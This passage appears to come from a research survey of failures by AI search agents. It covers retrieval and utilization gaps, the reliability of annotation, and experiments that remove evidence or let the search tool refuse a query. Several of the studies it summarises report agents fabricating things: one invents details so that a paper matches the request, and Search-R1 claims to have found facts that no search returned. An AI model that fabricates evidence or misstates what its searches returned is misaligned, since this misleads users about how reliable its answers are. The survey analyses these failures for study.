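Coverage gaps made up a larger share of failures for agents that made fewer tool calls. The median number of calls per failed run ranged from 5 to 75 across the eight agents. Coverage gaps accounted for 29% to 33% of failures for the agents that made the fewest calls and 16% to 19% for those that made the most. The correlation between the number of calls and the share of coverage gaps was −0.88.

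The number of calls understates how much some agents search, because they put several queries or web addresses into one call. Qwen3.5-397B averaged 6.9 calls per failed run but 25.5 separate queries and page visits.

Liang and colleagues argue that more searching moves failures to a later stage instead of removing them. Each cause's share of failures cannot establish this on its own. Suppose an agent fails on 60 of 100 questions, 20 of them because of coverage gaps, and extra searching fixes 12 of those 20. Coverage gaps then fall from 33% to 17% of failures and all other causes rise from 67% to 83%, even though there are still 40 other failures and the agent answers 12 more questions correctly.

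An agent can also stop searching far too soon. *SciExplore* (Tang, Fang et al., 2026) tested agents on 103 expert-written scientific research tasks. One task asks which mutations in the gene RNLS are associated with amyloid deposits in the brain, and how common they are in the Amish population. The agent searched for the gene and the condition together, found no direct match on the first page of results, and concluded that there was no evidence of any such mutation in the scientific literature or public databases. Tang and colleagues suggest that it could have looked up the condition in a catalogue of genetic studies and then checked for the gene.

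Tang and colleagues also describe the opposite response. Another agent, asked to identify a paper with more than 50 references and five spectra in its sixth figure, found one on the right topic and invented details to make it fit. They do not report how common either response is, so these cases illustrate what agents do after a miss but don't help with the count.

### Failures that SearchAuditBench leaves out

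Liang and colleagues started with 3,500 runs. Of these, 3,288 ended with an answer that could be graded, and an LLM judge marked 1,674 answers wrong. The annotators then discarded 431 of the failed runs, about a quarter. In some, the answer was acceptable after all, the question was flawed, part of the record was missing, or no single error stood out. In others, the decisive evidence never appeared and the agent wasn't to blame, for instance because the search tool returned nothing throughout or every promising page was unreachable.

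That last rule biases the share for missing evidence downwards, because it removes runs in which the tool could not supply the passage but keeps those in which the agent failed to ask for it. Liang and colleagues do not say how many runs they discarded for each reason. If 100 of the 431 discarded runs were removed because the tool could not supply the passage, restoring them would raise the share from 22.8% to 28.6%. If all 431 were removed for that reason, the share would be 42.7%.

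A less visible bias works in the same direction. The annotators had to diagnose each failure from the recorded run, without searching the web themselves. They could see when an agent had ignored an obvious line of search, but not when a sensible query had narrowly failed to return the decisive page. The guidelines also told them not to mark an exploratory query as the error just because it was unhelpful. In such a run, an annotator would tend to blame something visible, such as a hasty choice of candidate. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) similarly had its annotators exclude infrastructure failures and not penalise individual searches that failed.

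Automatic counts give higher shares, partly because they don't account for which mistake came first. Liu, Zhu and colleagues found that five of six agents had retrieved no gold document in 51.6% to 64.1% of their errors. Their count includes unfinished runs, which SearchAuditBench leaves out.

### How reliable the labels are

Four members of the research team labelled the runs, with only one person reading each run. Before they started, Claude Opus 4.6 read the question, the agent's answer, the correct answer and the whole run, then suggested where the error might be and which cause to assign. The annotators could change or reject these suggestions, but Liang and colleagues do not report how often they did. Annotators had an average of 65,100 tokens to read per run, so they might well accept a plausible suggestion.

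When only one person reads each run, there is no way to measure how often two readers would agree. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) reduced this problem by having three experts discuss uncertain cases and cross-check the labels. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) measured agreement between independent annotators with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Alpha was 0.72 for the component responsible and 0.64 for the step where the failure began. Both studies concern teams of agents, so these figures are only a rough guide to search runs.

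Liang and colleagues also tested whether language models could reproduce the human labels. Their system, SearchAuditor, audits each run three times: once without a set procedure, once by working backwards from conditions that the answer doesn't meet, and once by going through the agent's decisions in order. Another call to the model compares the three reports and picks a cause and a step. With GPT-5.5, the system matched the annotator's cause in 54.8% of runs and the exact step in 44.9%. Always choosing the most common cause would match the annotator's cause in 27.2% of runs. Some of the disagreements may be mistakes by the annotators, but nobody can tell how many without a second human reader.

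### Testing a diagnosis by resuming the run

Two careful readers could agree on a label and both be wrong about the cause. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that a reader cannot tell from a finished transcript whether something caused the failure or merely accompanied it. A researcher has to change the suspected step and run the agent again to find out. The annotators of SearchAuditBench judged whether correcting a step would have made the right answer attainable, but did not test those judgments.

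Liang and colleagues came closer to such a test in a separate experiment with 335 questions about recently published facts. Kimi-K2.6 answered 213 of them incorrectly. SearchAuditor diagnosed each failed run and wrote specific instructions for repairing it, without seeing the correct answer. The agent then resumed from the suspected error with these instructions, which fixed 37 runs. Starting again fixed 20, and resuming from the same point with only a general reminder to reconsider the approach fixed 12.

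The specific advice helped, but a repaired run doesn't prove that the diagnosis was right. The instructions came from a different model, GPT-5.5, and could include new search terms that would have helped whatever the original mistake was. The results also don't separate the repaired runs by root cause, so they don't show whether agents recover more easily from a coverage gap than from a mishandled candidate.

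## Failures counted against labelled evidence

When annotators have marked the documents that support each answer, a researcher can count failures without reading any runs. A short program checks whether the agent's searches returned the marked documents, and it gives the same count no matter who uses it. But the program checks only the search results, so it can't determine whether the agent read a document, whether it needed that document, or which mistake came first.

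### Six agents with one search tool

Liu, Zhu and colleagues made the most detailed count of this kind. They gave six open-weight models the same ReAct loop, the same dense retriever and the 830 questions of BrowseComp-Plus. Three were mid-sized (gpt-oss-120b, Tongyi DeepResearch and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B) and three were much larger (DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.1). Each run could last up to 128 turns or 150 minutes. GPT-4o judged the answers, and accuracy ranged from 38.0% for gpt-oss-120b to 74.1% for GLM 5.1.

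Liu, Zhu and colleagues divide failures by whether the agent's searches returned a gold document, which is one labelled as containing the final answer. A failure is a retrieval gap if the searches returned no gold document and a utilization gap if they returned at least one. They also count runs that end without an answer as failures and classify them the same way.

Retrieval gaps made up 51.6% to 64.1% of failures for five agents and 48.0% for Kimi K2.6. Agents with similar shares can still differ greatly in how often they miss evidence. The shares for GLM 5.1 and Tongyi DeepResearch were within six points, but Tongyi failed on nearly twice as many questions, so it had far more retrieval gaps.

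Each group has two subtypes:

| Subtype | What the searches returned |
|---|---|
| Directional retrieval gap | No labelled document at all, not even one that supports a clue |
| Last-hop retrieval gap | A document that supports a clue, but no gold document |
| Boundary utilization gap | Some of the gold documents |
| True extraction failure | All of the gold documents |

Directional gaps made up 55% to 67% of each agent's retrieval gaps, so in most of these runs the agent never reached the right topic, rather than being one document short of the answer.

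One of the study's examples shows how an agent can end up on the wrong topic. The question describes a state through clues about its capitol building, its population growth, its governor's marriage and the foreign region it borders. The state is Idaho and the answer is the mountain bluebird. GLM 5.1 took the border clue to mean that the state itself could be foreign. It settled on Uttarakhand in India, interpreted the other clues to fit, and answered with the Himalayan monal. Kimi K2.6 checked American states one by one until it reached Idaho. The two agents made almost the same number of searches, 38 and 37.

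A run can count as a utilization gap even if the agent never opened the evidence, because a gold document counts as retrieved once it appears in a result list. *Search, Inspect, Fetch* classifies such runs separately, as selection failures. In one, the result list contained three of the four gold pages for a question whose answer is the Taj-ul-Masajid, but the agent opened none of them. It instead opened two sections of a page listing the largest mosques and answered "Faisal Mosque". Liu, Zhu and colleagues would count this run as a utilization gap.

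Missing a gold document can also be harmless. *CORE* notes that in a subset of BrowseComp-Plus, several labelled documents can establish the same fact, and some are near duplicates. An agent that found two of three such documents may have had everything it needed. Liu, Zhu and colleagues suggest that boundary cases hide some retrieval failures, particularly for gpt-oss-120b, where these cases make up 43.2% of utilization gaps, but some of them may be harmless misses.

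### The same question with and without a gold document

The questions on which agents miss evidence may also be hard for other reasons. To control for this, Liu, Zhu and colleagues compared agents on the same question. On 366 questions, some agents retrieved a gold document and others did not. The agents that retrieved one were correct 73.8% of the time. The others were correct 2.2% of the time, so these models could rarely answer from memory or by guessing.

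The difference of 71.6 points probably overstates what the document contributes. An agent that already suspects the answer can search for it by name, so it is more likely both to retrieve a gold document and to answer correctly. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate skill at writing queries from knowledge that guides the queries. Stronger agents are also more likely to find the document. When the researchers adjusted for recall, each stronger agent's lead over gpt-oss-120b shrank by 56% to 60%, so something other than recall accounts for the rest of the lead.

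All six agents used the same retriever, yet their average recall of gold documents ranged from 52.0% to 78.7%. Liu, Zhu and colleagues conclude that retrieval gaps come from the agents' queries rather than the retriever. This is convincing for the 366 questions, because another agent's query did return a gold document. The argument is weaker for questions on which all six agents failed to find one. Those documents may have been unreachable, and differences between agents on other questions don't show whether they were.

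### Early evidence and long tails

To see when agents retrieve evidence, Liu, Zhu and colleagues split each run into episodes, each made up of one search and any documents the agent opens before the next search. In 77.5% to 93.6% of episodes, depending on the agent, the agent retrieved no new labelled documents.

Agents that find a gold document usually do so early. After five episodes, GLM 5.1 had found one in 51.9% of its runs and Tongyi in 28.8%. After 25, every agent was within 4 to 10 points of its final figure, and these final figures ranged from 59.6% to 86.0%. The researchers estimate that a limit of 20 episodes would preserve 86.3% to 92.4% of each agent's correct answers. This is an upper bound because it assumes that an agent that had found a gold document by then would give the same answer without its later searches.

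Failed runs were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as successful ones, but their last new evidence arrived only 0.6 to 6.7 episodes later than in successful runs. The searches after that point added nothing. Stopping sooner would save effort but would not find the missing evidence. The researchers think agents search for so long largely because they have not found the answer. When agents disagreed on a question, the ones that got it right had made 14 fewer searches on average.

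Repeated queries explain little of the tail of wasted searches, most of which used new wording but still found nothing new. gpt-oss-120b, which searched the most and scored the lowest, had the highest rate of repetition, but only 5.0% of its queries nearly duplicated the one before. For the other agents, the figure was at most 1.5% after the researchers excluded malformed search calls.

A long search can also end without an answer. Kimi K2.6 left 16.5% of all questions unfinished, more than half of its failures. Retrieval gaps made up 24.4% of its wrong answers but 48.0% of its failures overall, which implies that about 68% of its unfinished runs had found no gold document. When Kimi missed the evidence, it more often reached its limit before answering than gave a wrong answer.

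Tongyi left 38.0% of questions unfinished, mostly because its context filled up. Excluding those runs lowers its retrieval-gap share from 56.9% to 39.0%. The numbers Liu, Zhu and colleagues report imply that about 62% of the unfinished runs had retrieved no gold document. They explain the fall by saying that the unfinished runs had often already retrieved one, but excluding such runs would raise the share.

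### The ceiling with all the evidence supplied

Liu, Zhu and colleagues also removed the search tools and gave GPT-4o the labelled documents directly. It answered 87.5% of questions correctly with all the evidence documents and 87.4% with only the gold ones, while the six agents averaged 59.5%. The 28-point difference can't be attributed to better retrieval alone, because GPT-4o also replaced the agents' own models and received a clean set of documents with no search history.

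GPT-4o still failed on 12.5% of questions, and some of those questions may be faulty. *FineVerify* (2026) found errors in 10 of 200 BrowseComp-Plus questions. Some had an inconsistency in the question, answer or evidence, and others had more than one valid answer. If an agent retrieves a gold document for such a question and gives a reasonable answer that differs from the reference, the run counts as a utilization gap.

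Formatting is a less convincing explanation for utilization gaps. Liu, Zhu and colleagues measured the string similarity between each wrong answer and the reference, and found a close match for 19.9% of Kimi's wrong answers. They suggest that cleaning up capitals and markup would recover roughly that share. But GPT-4o had already judged these answers wrong, even though it could ignore formatting. String similarity also does not distinguish a badly formatted answer from a wrong one that looks similar. In the earlier question about Austin, the agent answered 1836 instead of 1839, and the two strings have a similarity of 0.75, which is within the range that the researchers call format errors.

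### The same loop on the open web

Search agents don't usually work with a fixed corpus and known evidence, so Liu, Zhu and colleagues repeated the study on 200 BrowseComp questions with a commercial web search service. Four of the agents completed it within budget. The open web has no evidence labels, so a language model listed the facts each question required and judged whether the agent had gathered enough of them. The researchers counted a failure as a retrieval gap if the agent had not.

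By this measure, retrieval gaps made up 68% to 88% of errors. Part of the increase is probably due to the stricter rule, since gathering enough facts to answer is harder than retrieving one gold document. The web search service may also not have indexed some necessary pages, which cannot happen with BrowseComp-Plus. Accuracy again rose with the amount of evidence gathered but not with the number of tool calls, though four agents are too few to establish a pattern.

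### Failures without a search

An agent can also miss evidence because it never searches. *CIVI* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens on questions about public services in Canada, the United States and Australia. It tests ten models on 4,097 multiple-choice questions, each written from a single government web page. Each question has eight options, and an answer is correct only if it includes every right option and no wrong one. The models could search in up to three rounds and retrieve up to ten pages.

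To diagnose each wrong answer, the researchers turned off search, gave the model the source page and asked again. If the answer was still wrong, they recorded a comprehension failure. If it was now correct, they checked the log of the original run. The model had never searched in 34.5% of failures, and had searched without retrieving the source page in 37.6%. In the rest of the corrected cases, it had retrieved the page but still answered wrongly.

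The share of failures from never searching depends heavily on how often each model searches. Gemini 3 Flash searched on 13.5% of questions and DeepSeek V3.2 on 99.8%. A model that always searches cannot fail this way, so its misses fall into other categories. The two kinds of miss together accounted for 48.9% of DeepSeek V3.2's failures and 92.9% of Gemini 3 Flash's.

A search would not necessarily have fixed the 34.5%. In the rerun, the model answered correctly when given the page, but with search it would have had to find that page itself, and models that searched often failed to find it. Access to search raised accuracy by 10.0 points on average compared with answering from memory. The check also looks for one specific web address, so a model that found the same fee or deadline on another official page counts as having missed the source.

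In *Search Wisely*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked at individual steps instead of whole runs. They studied R1-Searcher and Search-R1, two agents trained with reinforcement learning to decide when to search, on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue and a small multi-hop set called Bamboogle. For each step in which an agent relied on its own reasoning, they got a reference answer from a stronger model. R1-Searcher was wrong in 63% of these steps and Search-R1 in 34%.

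Wu and colleagues' label for these errors, "under-search", is too broad. An agent can have all the evidence in its context and still draw the wrong conclusion, and the stronger model's reference answer may be wrong. These figures are also not directly comparable with CIVI's 34.5%, which is a share of wrong answers, because they are error rates among steps without a search.

Another of their measurements comes closer by comparing the number of searches with the number of hops in each question. On MuSiQue, R1-Searcher made fewer searches than hops on 21.8% of questions. It got 13% of those questions right, against 32% when the two numbers matched. These short runs account for about 26% of its wrong answers on MuSiQue. For Search-R1 the figure is only 9%, and 55% of its wrong answers came from runs with more searches than hops. The two agents thus had opposite search habits, although they were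 built on the same 7-billion-parameter model.

### Wrong answers with complete evidence

Nahid and Rafiei (2025), in *PRISM*, instead counted errors in which nothing was missing. Their system receives a small pool of passages with each question, 10 for HotpotQA and 20 for MuSiQue, and selects those it classifies as necessary. One component selects passages strictly, and another checks the rejected ones for any the first missed. A separate model then answers from the selection. The system is not a ReAct agent and does not search a large corpus.

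Recall was perfect for about 37% of the answers that did not match the reference on HotpotQA, 33% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 53% (97 of 181) on MuSiQue. Because Nahid and Rafiei required an exact match, these counts include some correct answers that were worded differently, and so overstate how often the model misused complete evidence.

When at least one labelled fact was missing, the system still answered correctly 43% of the time on HotpotQA but only 15% on MuSiQue. A missing fact is therefore a stronger sign of a wrong answer on MuSiQue, whose designers tried to make every hop necessary. Attributing every HotpotQA failure with a missing passage to retrieval will include some failures in which the system did not need that passage.

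### One run under three rules

Researchers can agree on everything that happened in a run and still disagree about the cause, as an invented example shows. The question asks when the birthplace of the architect of Tarn Bridge got its first railway station. Answering it requires three passages. The first names the architect, Ada Lund. The second, a biography, gives her birthplace as Estvik. The third, a page about the regional railway, gives 1864 as the year Estvik's station opened.

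1. The agent searches for the architect of Tarn Bridge and retrieves the first passage.
2. It searches for Ada Lund's birthplace. The biography does not come back, but a newspaper notice mentions "Ada Lund of Norby". The agent concludes that Lund was born in Norby.
3. It searches for Norby's first railway station and retrieves the railway page, which lists both towns: Norby in 1871 and Estvik in 1864.
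4. It answers 1871.

| Rule | Deciding fact | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent retrieve no gold document? | The railway page contains the answer, and the agent retrieved it | Utilization gap |
| Did any required passage stay missing? | The biography never came back | Missing evidence |
| What was the earliest decisive error? | The agent treated "of Norby" as a birthplace | Unverified source reliance |

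The first label is the most misleading. The agent had retrieved the right year but had no reason to choose it, because it had never read that Lund came from Estvik. The label also depends on luck. If the third search had returned a page about Norby alone, the run would have been labelled a retrieval gap, even with the same reasoning and queries.

The second label identifies the passage that would have helped but omits the agent's mistake. A more careful agent would have noticed that "of Norby" might mean Lund's home at the time, and would have searched again. The third label records that mistake but not the failed search that led to it.

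Kimi K2.6's retrieval share varies widely with how failures are counted, even though the model, questions and searches stay the same. The rule about gold documents gives 48.0%. Only 71.4% of Kimi's utilization gaps had every gold document, so a stricter rule that counts any missing gold document gives about 63%. Keeping the original rule but leaving out unfinished runs gives 24.4%.

The last figure is close to the 22.8% that Liang and colleagues report for coverage gaps, but this is a coincidence. Their figure covers eight agents on other sets of questions and counts only runs in which the failure to look came first. Yao and colleagues' 23% on HotpotQA is also narrower, because it covers only searches that visibly returned nothing useful.

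Even two rules for finding the earliest error can disagree, because they use different labels. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) assigns each failed run to the first stage at which it became unrecoverable, and finds that about 78% of failures on BrowseComp happened during exploration, before the agent had a reliable direction. Liang and colleagues would divide many of these runs among coverage gaps, mishandled candidates and unchecked sources. The exploration category therefore includes much more than runs in which the agent never looked for the evidence.

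The order of the checks also affects the failure counts. In *Before Reasoning Can Fail*, Roh and Han (2026) automatically labelled 3,807 wrong runs by GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini. They first checked whether the agent had read enough. A run failed this check if the agent read no passage, if the answer appeared only in search snippets, or if the passages it read covered less than 80% of the names in the question. They checked whether the searches had returned any gold evidence only later. A run in which the agent found nothing useful and answered without reading therefore counts as a reading failure. This order limits retrieval failures to at most about a fifth of the wrong runs, however many runs lacked evidence.

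The reading failures in Roh and Han's study were still real. Roh and Han returned to the questions GPT-5-mini had answered without reading anything and made it read at least one passage before answering. Accuracy rose by 14.9 points on HotpotQA and MuSiQue and by 19.9 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Requiring the agent to read could help only if the earlier searches had often returned something useful, or if reading a passage led it to search better.

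*Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* finds that the labelled passage was missing at 30.7% of 6,401 hops in MuSiQue. The share of questions with incomplete evidence will normally be higher than the share of hops with a missing passage, because a four-hop question has incomplete evidence even if only one of its four passages is missing.

### What the questions and the agents explain

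Other factors are easier to see when the rule is held fixed. *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* reports how often its agent gave an inexact answer after reading all the required paragraphs and how often it did so with at least one missing. The table shows these figures as shares of the inexact answers, alongside the corresponding shares from Nahid and Rafiei.

| System | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
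|---|---|---|---|
| *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction*, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 8% | 63% |
| *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction*, GPT-4.1 Mini | 53% | 23% | 68% |
| Nahid and Rafiei | 63% | 67% | 46% |

The first two rows use the same method and rule but different questions. With Claude Haiku 4.5, missing evidence accompanies 8% of inexact answers on one data set and 63% on another. *Explore Before Committing* finds an even larger difference with its own rule, with exploration failures at about 78% on BrowseComp and about 6% on GAIA, a set of varied tasks for general-purpose assistants. BrowseComp's clues fit many possible starting points, so an agent can spend most of a run looking in the wrong place.

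Each column of the table compares systems on the same data set. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the share ranges from 8% to 67%. The rules are similar but may not be identical, since Nahid and Rafiei refer to missing "facts", which in that data set can be single sentences. Their system also selects from a supplied pool. But agents also differ when they use the same tool. In *DetouR* (2026), reading errors make up 55% of wrong answers on 2WikiMultiHopQA, which is between the two extremes.

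The ranking of the data sets also varies. MuSiQue has the highest share of missing evidence in the first two rows and the lowest in the third. How hard a data set is to search depends on what the system has to search through. A system that receives 20 passages can easily include the right ones and then fail at the reasoning, while an agent that must use each passage to find the next can miss one and never reach the rest.

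Stronger models tend to fail at a later step, though not uniformly. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) uses one rule to classify the failures of many models that answer questions from a collection of documents. When the strongest models failed, they had mostly found the right document but did not extract the answer. Among mid-range models, the GPT-4.1 family and Claude Haiku 4.5 had the same problem, whereas Qwen3-VL and GLM-4.6V Flash often failed to find the document. The rule relies on the sources each model cites, so a model that read the right document but cited another would count as a retrieval failure.

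BrowseComp shows a similar contrast. *ArcticSwarm* (2026) describes a team of GPT-5 agents that gave confident wrong answers to 169 of the benchmark's 1,266 questions. The correct answer appeared somewhere in the record in 64% of those cases. In SearchAuditBench, which draws some of its questions from BrowseComp, the correct answer appeared in the retrieved text in only 25.0% of failed runs. GPT-5 may have searched better than the open-weight models, but a team also produces more text in which a name or a number can turn up by chance. *ArcticSwarm* examined 40 of the cases that contained the correct answer and found that the wrong answer appeared at least three times in every record. It calls these cases failures of verification. Some may instead resemble the Tarn Bridge run, in which the correct answer was on the page but the passage that would have identified it was missing.

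## Experiments that remove the answer from the corpus

Researchers can measure the harm done by a missing passage by removing it and running the same agent on the same question again. Comparing the two runs helps separate that harm from the difficulty of the question, which counts of failed runs cannot do. If researchers remove the passage from the whole corpus, they also know that no search could have found it, and that the agent should abstain unless the model learned the answer in training.

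### A search tool that fails half the time

Chen, Shu and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this kind in *FireAct*. They compared two GPT-3.5 agents on 500 HotpotQA questions. One agent followed examples in its prompt, and the other had been trained on 500 successful GPT-4 trajectories. The researchers gave each Google search call a 50% chance of failing. In one version of the test, a failed call returned "None", and in the other it returned a random result from an earlier search.

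With a working search tool, the prompted agent scored 31.4% exact match. Its score fell to 20.8% when failed calls returned "None" and to 22.6% when they returned random results. The trained agent's score fell less, from 39.2% to 33.6% with "None" and 37.2% with random results. Chen, Shu and colleagues suggest that this is because its training trajectories included useless search results and showed how GPT-4 recovered from them.

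The passages in this test were still in the corpus, so a search that failed once could succeed on the next attempt. Retrying therefore helps in this test, but it is wasted effort when the corpus lacks the passage. The exact-match scores also don't show whether the agents invented more answers or gave up more often.

### Deleting one document from a run

In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) ran a ReAct agent built on the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 HotpotQA questions, with at most four searches per question. For each paragraph the agent had read, they went back to that point in the run, deleted only that paragraph from the search results and let the agent continue without it.

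They measured three effects of each deletion: how much the F1 of the final answer fell, how much worse the next query's results were, and how many extra turns the agent needed. They rescaled each effect to run from 0 to 1 and added the three together. The first two effects ranged from −1 to 1 and the third from −2 to 3, so a deletion that changed nothing scores

1/2 + 1/2 + 2/5 = 1.4

A higher score means that the agent did worse without the paragraph. The researchers also gave a model only the question and each paragraph, to see whether the paragraph helped it answer. In 35.7% of the 23,322 cases, the paragraph did not help this model, but the agent did worse without it. The researchers call such paragraphs bridge evidence.

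One question from Mukhopadhyay and colleagues asks for the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor, who passed bills on global warming. One paragraph names Linda Lingle as the sixth governor but doesn't mention her party. They argue that without this paragraph, the agent would never learn whose party to look up. However, they also report that the agent read at the first step that Lingle was the first Republican governor since 1962. That supplies both her name and her party, so the agent might have managed without the paragraph naming her as the sixth governor.

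The 35.7% is too high to be the share of paragraphs that the agent needed. It amounts to more than eight cases per question, while HotpotQA labels only two paragraphs per question. Deleting a paragraph also raised the F1 of the final answer by 0.02 on average. Any change to the context can alter the course of a run for better or worse, and the 35.7% includes most of the changes for the worse. The reader test hardly narrowed the figure down because, as the researchers acknowledge, the reader was so weak that only 3.3% of cases showed any benefit from the paragraph.

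Their study of names is more convincing. Names concentrated in the articles a question requires appeared in the agent's next query 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for names that appeared only in other documents. This fits the explanation of the North Star run, in which the agent took the name for its next search from what it had just read. But the study uses ordinary runs, so it doesn't show what an agent does when it never reads the right name.

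### Questions with their articles deleted

Chandradevan and colleagues removed everything that could answer a question. They used the 2018 Wikipedia corpus of 21 million passages and a BM25 retriever. They took questions from Natural Questions, which people had typed into Google, and only those with a bridge entity from HotpotQA.

They kept a question only if BM25 ranked a passage containing the answer in its top 20 and no other passage in the top 50 contained the answer once the required articles were removed. They also dropped questions with yes-or-no or purely numerical answers, which an agent could guess. These and other filters left 257 of 2,837 Natural Questions and 783 of 5,918 HotpotQA questions, from which they sampled 300.

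Each agent answered every question twice, with up to eight searches each time. In the first run, the corpus was intact. In the second, the search tool left out every passage from the required articles, about 30 per question, and any other passage that contained the answer, but it still returned a full list. The researchers checked all 266,969 passages that the agents saw in the second run, and none contained the answer. An agent that still answered correctly must have relied on memory or a lucky guess.

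The table gives the results with the ordinary search tool. The first percentage in each cell is for Natural Questions and the second for HotpotQA.

| Agent | Correct, articles present | Correct, articles deleted | Wrong, articles deleted | Abstained, articles deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 31.5 / 28.0 | 4.3 / 3.3 | 79.0 / 84.3 | 15.2 / 12.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.8 / 32.0 | 5.8 / 3.3 | 69.6 / 55.0 | 21.4 / 41.3 |
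| Search-R1 | 38.5 / 40.3 | 5.1 / 3.0 | 94.2 / 97.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.6 / 54.0 | 14.8 / 9.3 | 50.6 / 48.7 | 15.6 / 40.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 46.7 / 57.0 | 35.0 / 28.3 | 35.0 / 47.7 | 0.8 / 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.1 / 58.3 | 41.6 / 41.3 | 52.9 / 49.7 | 0.4 / 2.0 |

With the articles deleted, the Qwen agents and Search-R1 lost most of their correct answers. Claude Opus 5.5 lost only 12.5 points on Natural Questions and 17 on HotpotQA, because it could often answer from memory. It was still wrong about half the time and almost never abstained. Claude Sonnet 5.5 abstained just as rarely, but about 29% of its runs on Natural Questions and 22% on HotpotQA ended with no answer.

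In 65% of the wrong answers, the agent copied a span from an irrelevant passage that the tool had returned. The same kind of copying occurred in the question about Austin.

The Claude agents often searched for an answer they already suspected. The rule that hid any passage containing the answer removed at least one passage from the results of 27% to 36% of their searches, compared with 18% to 24% for the Qwen agents. When Claude had remembered the right answer, the tool could not return the confirmation it was looking for. Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 usually answered without that confirmation.

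The error rates in the table are upper bounds because the scoring program looked for the reference answer word for word and marked some correct answers wrong. This affects runs with and without the articles, so it can't explain the large drops in accuracy.

The deletions also leave agents with less evidence than most natural misses do. In an ordinary run, an agent often finds one required passage and misses another, as in the Tarn Bridge example. The HotpotQA agents lost both articles, so the experiment doesn't show how often an agent abstains when it has only half the evidence.

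### A search tool that reports a miss

Chandradevan and colleagues then changed the tool so that it could refuse a search, returning a short message instead of passages. To test how agents respond when every refusal is justified, they first used an oracle, a trigger given information about which questions had lost their articles. It refused every search on those questions and none on the others. The agents' instructions did not mention that the tool might refuse.

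They tried five forms of refusal. The last column gives the average abstention rate of Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 on the questions with deleted articles.

| Form | What the tool returned | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool | The five best remaining passages | 24.4% |
| Soft warning | The same passages, with a warning that they may be irrelevant | 29.2% |
| Empty list | A result list with nothing in it | 79.4% |
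| Bare code | A code meaning "no result" | 79.5% |
| Explanation | The code, and a statement that the index may not contain the information | 83.7% |
| Directive | The explanation, and advice to try another query or answer "unknown" | 92.5% |

With the explanation, these agents' wrong answers fell from 64.5% to 10.5%. The soft warning did little, probably because the agent still had passages to draw an answer from. A system prompt instruction to answer "unknown" when the search results gave no evidence raised abstention only to 32.3%.

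The agents' results varied widely around the average. On Natural Questions, the explanation raised Qwen3-32B's abstention rate to 99.6% but Haiku's only from 15.6% to 34.2%. The directive raised Haiku's rate to 69.6%, so the wording matters much more for some agents than for others.

Even with the explanation, Search-R1 abstained on less than 1% of questions and was still wrong on about 94%. Its training had rewarded only answers that matched the reference, so it had never been rewarded for replying "unknown". The refusals did increase its searches per question, from 2.9 to 4.6 on Natural Questions and from 3.5 to 5.2 on HotpotQA.

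In 72% of its wrong runs, Search-R1 also wrote in its reasoning that it had found something that no search had returned. For example, after four refusals in a row, it wrote that it had "found out" that Polonius is the father of Laertes. This is true of the characters in *Hamlet*, but no search had returned it, as with the film in the About Time run.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 also mostly ignored the refusals. The explanation raised their average abstention rate from 1.4% to 3.2%, and they answered 39% of the questions correctly from memory. Sonnet searched about twice as often on Natural Questions before answering, but Opus did not search more. The instruction in the system prompt worked better for these two, raising abstention to 17.3%.

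An agent that knows many answers loses correct ones when it abstains. The system-prompt instruction raised Opus's abstention rate on Natural Questions from 0.4% to 21.4%, but its correct answers fell by 19.4 points and its wrong answers by only 2.3. Opus did follow the instruction, which asked for evidence rather than a good guess. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the user needs an answer with a source or would accept one from memory.

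### Detecting a miss

Outside an experiment, the tool has to work out for itself that a search has missed. Chandradevan and colleagues tested three main kinds of detector:

- A statistical model looks at 14 features of the BM25 scores, such as the gap between the first passage and those below it.
- A reranker, a model that reads the query and a passage together, scores how well they match. The tool refuses if even the best passage scores too low.
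- Qwen3-8B acts as a judge and removes each passage that could neither support an answer nor supply the bridge entity. The tool refuses if no passage is left.

The researchers set the thresholds of the first two detectors so that at most 5% of answerable calibration questions received a false refusal. They also tried a 10% limit for the reranker, and set no such limit for the judge. The table shows how the detectors performed on HotpotQA with Qwen3-8B as the agent and the explanation as the refusal message.

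| Detector | Unanswerable questions with at least one refusal | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Answerable questions with at least one false refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 12.3% | 0% |
| BM25 scores | 37.0% | 25.7% | 7.0% |
| Reranker, 5% limit | 39.3% | 32.0% | 6.0% |
| Reranker, 10% limit | 61.0% | 45.0% | 11.3% |
| Language-model judge | 71.0% | 57.0% | 34.3% |
| Oracle for single searches | 89.3% | 71.7% | 0% |
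| Oracle for whole questions | 100% | 97.3% | 0% |

The oracle for single searches refuses a search only when deleting the articles changed the results the agent would have seen. No detector that judges one search at a time could do better. The oracle for whole questions also refuses searches that would have returned the same irrelevant passages from the intact corpus.

Real detectors overlook some searches that miss the right article because the passages returned in its place still share words with the query and can score well. A stricter detector catches more of these searches but also rejects more that returned something useful.

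Chandradevan and colleagues conclude that for agents that obey refusals, the weak point is the detector, not the agent. This is convincing for Qwen3-8B, whose abstention rate rises steadily with the share of misses the detector catches, but less so for Haiku. On Natural Questions, the looser reranker refused at least one search on 64.6% of unanswerable questions, but Haiku's abstention rate rose only from 15.6% to 19.8%. Haiku made about four searches per question, so it could receive a refusal on one search and irrelevant passages on the next. A detector may have to catch nearly every miss in a run before such an agent abstains.

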